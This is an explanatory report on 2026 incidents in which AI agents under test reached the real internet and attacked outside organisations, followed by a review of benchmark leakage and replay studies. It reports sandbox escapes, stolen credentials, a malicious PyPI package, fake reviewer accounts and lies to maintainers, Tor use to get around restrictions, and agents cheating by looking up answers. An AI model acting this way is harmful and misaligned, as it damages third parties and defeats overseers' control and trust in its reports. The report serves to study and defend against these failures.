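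Removing the impossible tasks would still help, since they gave many agents their reason to look for another route, but it would not solve the problem. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board and the attacks as tasks got harder and as the agents reasoned for longer, and a test of maximum ability needs hard tasks and long runs. Testers also can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible, so they have to build the sandbox assuming that some agents will get stuck and try to leave.

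### Earlier escapes

OpenAI had seen a small case of this in 2024. Its system card for the o1 model, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a capture-the-flag task in which the practice machine failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the machine and get the flag. The model did not escape the sandbox in the strict sense, because the interface was open, and it harmed nobody outside the test.

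In April 2026, Anthropic reported a true escape in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher had asked an early version of the model to try to get out of a sandbox that could reach only a few approved services. The model succeeded and gained wider internet access. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Both cases were warnings for OpenAI. The o1 model had gone outside its task when the task became impossible, and Mythos Preview had turned limited network access into general access. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, working together, did both without being asked to escape.

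### Do the test conditions excuse it?

OpenAI stresses that the models ran without the safety classifiers and standing instructions its products have. They also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

This limits what we can infer about ordinary use, and the incident doesn't show that a customer's coding agent is likely to break into another company. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since it was measuring the most the models could do.

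But this reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a system that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't affect the score unless someone stops the run. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, where the agents had the fewest restrictions.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack using commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters, which the agents had lacked, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on their own computers instead.

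OpenAI also points out that the main model was never meant for release. It had called the model "pre-release" on July 21, but corrected this a week later, describing it as a research prototype for internal use only. That matters to customers, who were never going to receive the model, but Hugging Face's servers were exposed as soon as it could reach the internet, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others copied or read private data.

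A model that nobody plans to release may even be more dangerous to test, because its developer has no launch deadline for making it safe. The AI Act's exemptions for unreleased systems also cover this kind of model most easily.

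## What went wrong in tests with an open internet connection?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get online. In most of the other incidents made public in 2026, the internet connection was already open. The testing firm Irregular had left it open by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to get into real organisations' systems. AISI opened the connection on purpose, and one of its agents then tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code.

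### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own past tests. Anthropic started on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents, all in environments that Irregular had built. It disclosed them in a post on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found a fourth incident in runs that its first search had missed. Its longer assessment, published on September 9, covers all four incidents and corrects the July post on several points.

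All four tests were capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. Each agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, so one that got stuck had plenty of time to find the open connection.

The earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Because this made the task impossible, the model tried to end the run with a command, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

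The model also kept looking for the flag. It found a route to the internet and then a stranger's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise. It used a password stored in a file there to gain administrator control. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to access, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, which limits how much text it can process.

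Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to give up. That seems a reasonable view of the model's behavior, but the harness was still flawed. The open connection was in Irregular's environment, but the broken command for giving up was Anthropic's own. A working command would probably have ended the run before the agent reached any outsider.

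Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name was nearly identical to that of a fictional company in a test. The task was to find the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, the model searched more widely and found the real company. The same thing happened in four separate runs of the test, with the same company attacked each time.

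Anthropic's July post reported that in these runs the model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model changed records. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, took chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. In all four runs the model recognised that the company was real but carried on. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it assumed that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise, must be part of the exercise.

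Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, to try to get the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. The model thought it needed a phone number to get an email address, so it looked for money to buy a number and tried to use payment credentials. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

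Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, about an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials while checking the package, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing a second malicious package when the session timed out.

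The damage was small because the first people to install the package were professionals who expected malware. A programmer who installed it during that hour would have run the same code, probably without isolation.

The last of the four models was an unreleased research model. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model went looking for the target and got online through the exercise's machines. It then ran checks to find out whether it had reached the real internet, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

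After scanning about 9,000 possible targets, the model mistook the machines near its old one for other contestants' machines, but they belonged to organisations with no connection to the test. It broke in, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely. Late in the run, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

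In two of these four cases, the agent went outside the test environment after its target had disappeared. A harness that ended the run when the target stopped running might have prevented both. This check would be easy to add, and it wouldn't affect what the test measures, because an agent can't show any skill against a target that isn't running.

### What Anthropic took back

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By its account, the models attacked real systems because their testers had told them that nothing was real. The company also took some comfort from the fact that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped by itself.

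The September assessment withdraws the first claim and weakens the second. Anthropic now thinks its models tended to explain away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, since the model rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the end of the run.

The September account is better supported because Anthropic had more time and tested its explanations instead of relying mainly on what the models wrote in their reasoning. The July account was partly right, since Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a tester who accepts only the July account might close the connection and consider the problem solved, although the same model could behave the same way the next time someone leaves a connection open.

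The victims did not help find the incidents. On July 27, Anthropic notified the three affected organisations it then knew about, and the two it reached had not detected anything.

### The same evaluator, other laboratories

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. The fictional company in a capture-the-flag challenge shared its name with a real website's domain, and an OpenAI model mistakenly treated its environment as offline and attacked the real site. OpenAI reports that the model appeared to exploit a basic security weakness, and that it found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular has not identified any effect beyond the site's own data.

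Meta's case became public on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta declined to give more details about what the model did, according to a WUWM radio interview (2026), which makes this the least documented of the incidents.

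Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes another capture-the-flag exercise at Irregular in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system. It got into the other two with credentials it found in a public code repository. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

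Google had not announced any of this before *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. It attributed the episode to "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer doesn't want. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, in a remark reported by The Verge and quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

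This is too generous. Gemini did much better to stop than to carry on, as Opus 4.7 did, but it stopped only after it had got in. To the company, someone who guesses a password until it works has already broken in. Disclosure also shouldn't depend on whether the model meant any harm, because the three companies needed to know either way. Google did contact them, but Irregular says it had notified all the relevant laboratories by late July, so Google knew about seven weeks before the public did, while three competitors were publishing their own cases.

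### One cause or several?

Irregular says the public disclosures stem from one issue in a single evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Irregular had checked the fictional company's name against those of real companies but missed a little-known domain.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports his view and points out that Irregular has never published a total number of incidents. Woodward is right, because a clash of names explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but not a malicious package on PyPI or a target that switched itself off. Anthropic's incidents came from different challenges but shared the open connection.

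Irregular proposes to check names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time. This would help if the real domain appeared after Irregular designed the test, but not if it already existed and the original check was too shallow to find it. Irregular's explanation mostly suggests the latter. In either case, a name clash can't hurt anyone if the agent has no internet access.

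It is less clear why the agents could get online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Irregular told *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access. But a source told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did have internet access. If that is correct, the connection may have been a normal feature of some environments, and the mistake was telling the models they didn't have one. A short written agreement on what each environment could reach would have exposed the disagreement before the first run.

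Nobody has published the total number of victims, and adding up the laboratories' figures could count some victims twice. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the same domain. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system that looked like leftovers from a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them. Models from several laboratories may have accessed one small company's systems without the company noticing.

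### AISI leaves the connection open

AISI's incident happened while it was comparing an established cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, all with internet access. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

The prompt listed what was in and out of scope, but AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet or explained what they could use it for (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

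Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions, none authorised by AISI, against real people, organisations or services. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to attack the range through publicly available software. It searched GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, and picked an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly identified as connected to the task. It then proposed adding malicious code to the project. The sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces.

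The change needed approval, so the agent invented people to support it. It created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and used made-up names to email both of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. One outsider who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

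When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used its second account to back up the denial. It edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the change.

The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a GitHub login token, which another laboratory's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside network services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for the range, but the set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

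### An alert and an hour

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within about an hour of the alert.

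AISI responded well, and far more quickly than OpenAI did in the same month. It stopped everything before investigating, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. But AISI acted up to three days after the behaviour began. The alert came from general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the test, so it depended on the agent connecting in a conspicuous way. If GitHub had not restricted the agent's traffic, the agent might have had no reason to use Tor, and AISI might have found out later.

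AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. That description is reasonable, but two maintainers still had to deal with a persistent agent that lied to them. AISI also concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

AISI lists several causes, beginning with the agent's persistence. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring for the test. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that safety-trained models needed that instruction. The law firm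 Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards.

Agents attacked real targets when they had an open network and no classifiers, which Willison finds "entirely unsurprising". But agents in 112 of the 122 runs did not, and the other five models never did. The set-up allowed the attacks but did not make them inevitable, and the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal.

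AISI can most fairly be blamed for leaving an old judgement about risk in place. Internet access is a minor risk when a model can barely use a browser, but it becomes more serious once a model can run a 34-hour campaign under several identities. A tester could guard against this mistake by having permission for internet access expire whenever a new model arrives.

### The incidents side by side

| Test | Was access intended? | What the testers told the model | Who noticed | How long that took | Who was harmed |
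|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | No | No internet access | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About seven months | One outside party, including one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No internet access | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Up to about three months | One company and its users |
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI | No | No internet access | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic later found the cause | An hour for PyPI; up to about three months for Anthropic | A security company; 15 systems ran the package |
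| Anthropic research model | No | No internet access | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Up to about three months | Organisations near the original target |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | No | No internet access | Irregular | Not public | One website |
| Gemini | No | Not public | Irregular told the laboratories in late July | Two to three months | Three companies |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No | Not public | Not public | Not public | One company |
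| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Yes | Which networks were in scope, but no rules for using the internet | AISI's security team | Up to three days, then an hour to contain | No evidence of real-world harm |

AISI took the greater risk by deliberately opening the connection, yet it found its incident much sooner than the testers who thought their connections were closed. This may be partly luck, given Tor's role, but testers who believe an environment is sealed also have little reason to watch its outgoing traffic. Any traffic leaving a sealed environment is a sign that something has gone wrong, so a simple alarm on outgoing connections could have revealed Irregular's mistake on the first day.

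The table also suggests that telling a model it has no internet access is worse than telling it nothing. The statement doesn't block anything, and if it's false, it gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if it had told them the truth. Telling the truth isn't always enough, though. In the AISI case, the agents knew they had internet access, and some still targeted outsiders.

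### Rare events over many runs

In AISI's tests, all the unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, so the other nine affected runs used Mythos 5. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs.

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review were affected, or about one in 23,500. If each run has a probability *p* of going wrong, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Anthropic's rate, that chance is about 35% for 10,000 runs, and about 99% for a laboratory that puts ten models through 10,000 runs each.

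The 5,000-fold difference between these figures does not measure how much more dangerous AISI's test was, because AISI and Anthropic used different criteria. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including opening an account with an outside service. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into someone else's systems. Most of AISI's 19 actions would not meet that stricter standard, since they were failed attempts or preparations.

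The runs were also very different. AISI used a single difficult exercise and gave every agent an open connection. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered every cybersecurity test in which it thought a model could have got online. We don't know how many of those runs had a working connection, or how many of the models got stuck and went looking for one. If only 1,000 had done so, the rate among them would have been 0.6% instead of 0.004%.

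Anthropic's figure is also a minimum. Its first search missed the January incident, which brings the total to seven runs. Nobody outside Anthropic can correct the rate, because the company has not said how many runs were in the set it missed. AISI had only 122 runs to check and used both automated scanning and expert reading, but the small sample makes its rate uncertain. Even if the 43 Mythos 5 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

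But the runs weren't independent. One agent at AISI left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, as when GPT-5.6 Sol used another agent's login token. One run that went out of scope could therefore make the next more likely to do so. The runs' results were also related because the mistake in the prompt affected a number of them at once.

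In Anthropic's case, four of the six runs attacked the same company for the same reason. If those four count as one event, there were three events in 141,006 runs, and the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs falls from 35% to about 19%. But when an event happens, it is likely to involve several attacks on the same victim.

This calculation still assumes that every test carries the same risk, when most of the risk probably comes from a few faulty ones. Suppose a tester runs each of ten challenges 1,000 times. Nine are properly sealed, but the tenth has an open connection and a target with a real company's name, and in 1% of its runs the agent attacks that company. Across all ten challenges, that is only one run in 1,000, but the tester is almost certain to have an incident and should expect about ten, all against the same company. Halving the number of runs would still leave about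 five, while finding and fixing the faulty challenge would prevent them all.

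## How does information leak between a test and the outside?

Evaluation leakage is information crossing the boundary of a test, and it can spoil the test even if the agent attacks no one. An agent that can search the web may find the answers there, and its score is then weak evidence of the skill the tester wanted to measure. Private material can also get out of the test, and one run can leave behind something that a later run finds.

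### Answers on the web

Researchers often publish their test questions so that others can repeat the test, and copies then spread to sites the researchers don't control. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, measured how often search agents come across these copies. The team gave questions from three public benchmarks to three agents made by the search company Perplexity and logged every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any of those sources was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face.

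This happened on about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a set of science questions. In one case, the agent compared its own answer with the dataset's and gave the dataset's instead.

The researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions to test whether they were just easier than the others. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. The full effect of leaks was probably larger, because the researchers identified copies on only one website.

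Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for leaks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions. Many of these questions come from exams that students repost and discuss online. Tongyi Deep Research, the agent they mainly studied, retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set, but to only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a third set.

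Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The highest figure comes from a set of 149 questions, so it represents six answers at most. Their comparisons also assume that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard. Han and colleagues avoided this assumption by running the same questions twice.

### Answers in the files

Some agents can find the answers without the internet. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, asks an agent to fix a real bug in an open-source project. The tester gives the agent the project's code from before the bug was fixed. But a code repository also stores its history, which can still contain later changes after the visible files are rolled back. According to CAISI's *Background*, users of the benchmark found agents searching this history for information about the later code.

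The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developers, confirms that SWE-bench's official files still contained the fixes. This can inflate test scores, and training a model on such files can reward it for looking for the fixes. The developers saw this happen in a training experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B. They switched to corrected files for testing and cleaned their own training files.

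SWE-Bench Pro, designed as the benchmark's successor, had the same flaw in its repositories and a larger leak through the internet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model passed 351 tasks with solutions copied word for word from GitHub. It passed only 237 of those tasks once GitHub was blocked. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

Agents vary from run to run, so some of those passes could have been lost by chance. But chance should also turn some failures into passes. Dan and colleagues describe another team's repair of the same benchmark. After that team blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, so chance explains little of the drop in that case.

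CAISI found far lower rates when it searched its old transcripts in 2025. Agents succeeded by using leaked solutions in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for faulty tasks (NIST). The figures come from older models. CAISI calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "grader gaming", such as crashing a server to trigger a pass. The two need different fixes, because hiding the answers doesn't stop a grader from accepting bad work.

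Removing the answers doesn't stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 tasks from Linux and two other large software projects, with the network blocked and the later project history deleted. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The agents usually made an honest attempt first, then searched the project's history, and sometimes searched the rest of the machine.

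Gui believes the models learned this from training tasks that leaked their answers. The Qwen3-32B experiment makes that plausible, but Gui could not observe the models' training. The study may also count too much as cheating, including some searches through installed packages that an engineer might make for ordinary reasons.

### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model can solve 40% of tasks without help, and a leak lets it pass 10% of all tasks whether or not it could have solved them. If the leaked tasks are as hard as the rest, its observed score is 0.9 × 40% + 10%, or 46%.

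A competing model that solves 43% of tasks and never finds a leaked answer would score 43%. A buyer comparing the two would choose the weaker model, and would probably discover the mistake only when the model had to do work with no published answers.

A leak adds points only on tasks the model would otherwise fail, which is why blocking GitHub removed 114 passes instead of all 351. The model's score stays at 40% if it could have solved every leaked task anyway, and rises to 50% if it could have solved none of them. Gui's results suggest that the second case may be closer to the truth, because agents look for answers mainly when they are stuck.

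Two published scores may also come from tests run under different conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. It discovered this from the other testers' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear rule. A buyer comparing two vendors' scores could easily miss such a difference.

Looking things up is a useful skill, and a customer will be pleased if a coding agent finds a published fix for their bug. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) accounts for this by defining contamination relative to the ability that the tester claims to measure. Searching for the answer is legitimate in a test of research skills, but finding it that way spoils a test of whether the agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

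### What gets out

An agent that searches the web sends text to an outside company with every query. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how much these queries reveal. They built 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to combine invented company documents with public web pages. They then showed a second model only the agent's web queries and asked it to infer the company's private information.

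In one example, the agent searches the web twice for a grocery company's online traffic growth in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and uses that number in its next web query. Each query looks harmless, but someone who reads all three can infer the company's growth rate.

One small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, leaked private information in 34.0% of runs. Training it with a penalty for queries that revealed such information cut the rate to 6.5% and raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training a model only to do the task better made leaks more common. Instructions to protect privacy helped some models but not others.

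A buyer shouldn't expect 34% of its own trial runs to leak, because the researchers designed the tasks to encourage leaks, let the second model see every query, and counted partly correct guesses. But the study suggests that a buyer can't rely on a line in the prompt to protect real customer files in a trial with live web search. Invented records avoid the problem and are good enough for many trials.

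Login details can also leak, as a GitHub token did in AISI's test. No study seems to have measured how often agents leak test credentials or confidential test questions.

Confidential questions can leak through ordinary use. If the agent pastes a question into a search engine, the search company receives it. If the model runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor receives the whole test. People leak questions too. Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face can upload a public copy.

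Testers have to decide how much of their own records to publish. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing written solutions only on request, because published solutions could end up in training data or be found by agents during a test. But public transcripts helped SWE-bench's users work out how much the history flaw had affected its leaderboard. CAISI's compromise is to publish the records for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private.

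### What one run leaves for the next

The best evidence of leaks between runs comes from the July incidents. OpenAI's agents left each other notes in the package store, and agents in AISI's test reused GitHub accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Agents also look for leftovers unprompted. Some of Gui's agents searched temporary folders for old test files, but Gui had left nothing there.

A leak between runs can inflate a score substantially, because one success can make later runs pass too. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task, and the tester runs it ten times in sequence. If the first success leaves behind a solution that every later run finds and uses, run number *i* passes with probability 1 − 0.9ⁱ. The expected pass rate over the ten runs is then 41%, about four times the agent's true rate. The chance of at least one success in ten runs is 65% with or without the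 leak, so the leak matters less if the tester only wants to know whether the agent can ever succeed.

Changes left over from an agent's run can also make its score too low. SWE-Bench Pro originally graded each agent's work in the same sandbox the agent had used. In 44 runs by two models, the agent had edited a file that the grader also had to change, so the grader couldn't load its tests and recorded a failure.

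### Keeping the answers out

Using unpublished questions, the most obvious remedy, prevents the model from seeing the questions themselves in training, but this closes only one of the five routes that Angulo and colleagues identify. The model may still have read the documents a question is based on. For example, a private set of questions about genetic diseases could be based on published case reports that the model has read. The model may also have learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict, or practised so many similar questions that it knows the pattern. Finally, it may find the answer during the run.

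A buyer can avoid much of this by writing tasks from its own recent work, such as last month's support requests. It must then remove the recorded solutions from every file the agent can open. The tasks also become less useful with use, since a vendor that hosts the model may see them in the first trial.

Some test authors add a marker string, a unique sequence of characters that helps AI developers find the test files and leave them out of training data. This works only if developers check for the string and copies of the files still contain it. It does not stop an agent from opening a marked page during a run.

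Giving each run a clean environment removes files left by earlier runs. Dan and colleagues also grade the work in a clean environment. They save the agent's changes and apply them to a fresh copy of the project. This caught several agents that had faked a missing software component. Their work passed in the original sandbox but failed in the fresh copy, which didn't contain the fake. A fake inside the submitted changes would still pass, so the team checks the changes separately. A fresh sandbox doesn't clear anything stored elsewhere, such as the notes in OpenAI's package store.

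Restricting network access helps keep agents from finding answers on the web. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits its cybersecurity tests to package downloads and approved sites. A list of approved sites is safer than a list of blocked ones, because a tester is unlikely to know every site that has a copy of the answers.

### Finding leaks afterwards

Testers can also search the transcripts for answers the agent retrieved. CAISI has several AI models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and flag suspicious successes, and people then check the results. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic detector with human judgements on one set of medical questions. The detector found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms, though the set seems to have contained only about a dozen leaks. If a tester ran a detector this good on the transcripts behind the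 46% score above and reran every flagged task without the leak, the score would fall to about 41%, close to the true 40%.

A scan should check which pages and files the agent opened, because asking the agent what it did is much less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and that searching online for solutions was a common method. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

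Even a perfect scan of a transcript can't reliably detect an answer the model memorised in training, because recalling it may leave no trace. Transcripts are also poor evidence after a sandbox escape. Angulo and colleagues note that METR found altered transcripts when it investigated OpenAI's July incident.

A tester who finds a leaked answer can mark the task as failed or block the leak and run the task again. Anthropic did both when an improved scan found more leaks in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp. For a single agent, it marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it reran 11 flagged questions with the leaks blocked. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 percentage points.

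The choice can matter much more than that. If the testers had failed all 351 copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, the model would have lost 48 percentage points instead of about 16. Rerunning gives a better estimate of what a model can do, provided the tester has blocked every copy of the answer. But if the prompt banned looking up solutions, testers have good reason to fail those runs anyway, as CAISI recommends, so that a model can't gain by ignoring the rules.

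Whether a benchmark score includes retrieved answers depends on what the agent could reach in that particular run, so the benchmark's creators can't rule it out. Organisations that publish scores have to report what the agent could reach, but few do. Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Of the 21 that covered systems able to look up answers, only one fully described its controls. The two reviewers often disagreed about how to code this item, so the count is rough. Still, a buyer will usually have to ask the vendor what the agent could reach during the test and whether anyone checked the transcripts for copied answers.

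## Will the agent itself respect the limits of a test?

An agent often will, but testers can't count on it. When researchers recreated the 2026 incidents in simulation, most leading models sometimes attacked outsiders. Several did so in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. Clear instructions greatly reduce the rate of attacks, and some newer models do much better than Claude Mythos 5, the worst performer. It is less clear whether the newer models are more careful or just better at noticing that they are being tested.

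### Replaying the incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic saw its incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models seemed to have mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault for biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could harm someone.

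Anthropic tested the July explanation on three of the four models. It changed the evidence each model saw, then re-ran the model from a chosen point in the record of its incident. If a model had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, stronger evidence that the target was real should have made it stop.

Mythos 5, which had put a malicious package on PyPI, mostly did not respect the limits of its test. Just before the model committed to this plan, the researchers added signs that the internet connection was genuine. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated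 way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged this up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did.

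Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already knew that the company it was attacking was real, so a record showing that the business was years old made no difference. But a banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut that share to zero. The model would respect a refusal of permission, but its reasoning addressed whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

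Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But Anthropic thinks the model's decisions may be closely related, in which case it might have continued indefinitely.

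These replays probably overstate how often a model would misbehave in a fresh run, because each one starts partway through a record in which a model may already have been behaving badly. In the longer replays, another Claude model also made up the responses to the agent's commands. Comparisons between two versions of the same replay are more reliable than any single rate. Anthropic also searched the models' internal activity for doubts they had not written down, but found only weak hints.

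### Knowing that an attack is harmful

AISI found a similar problem when it investigated its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a feature of long runs called compaction. When the record of a run gets too long for the model to process, the model summarises it and continues from the summary.

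The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as characters. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

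With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as well as carrying it out. When they then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

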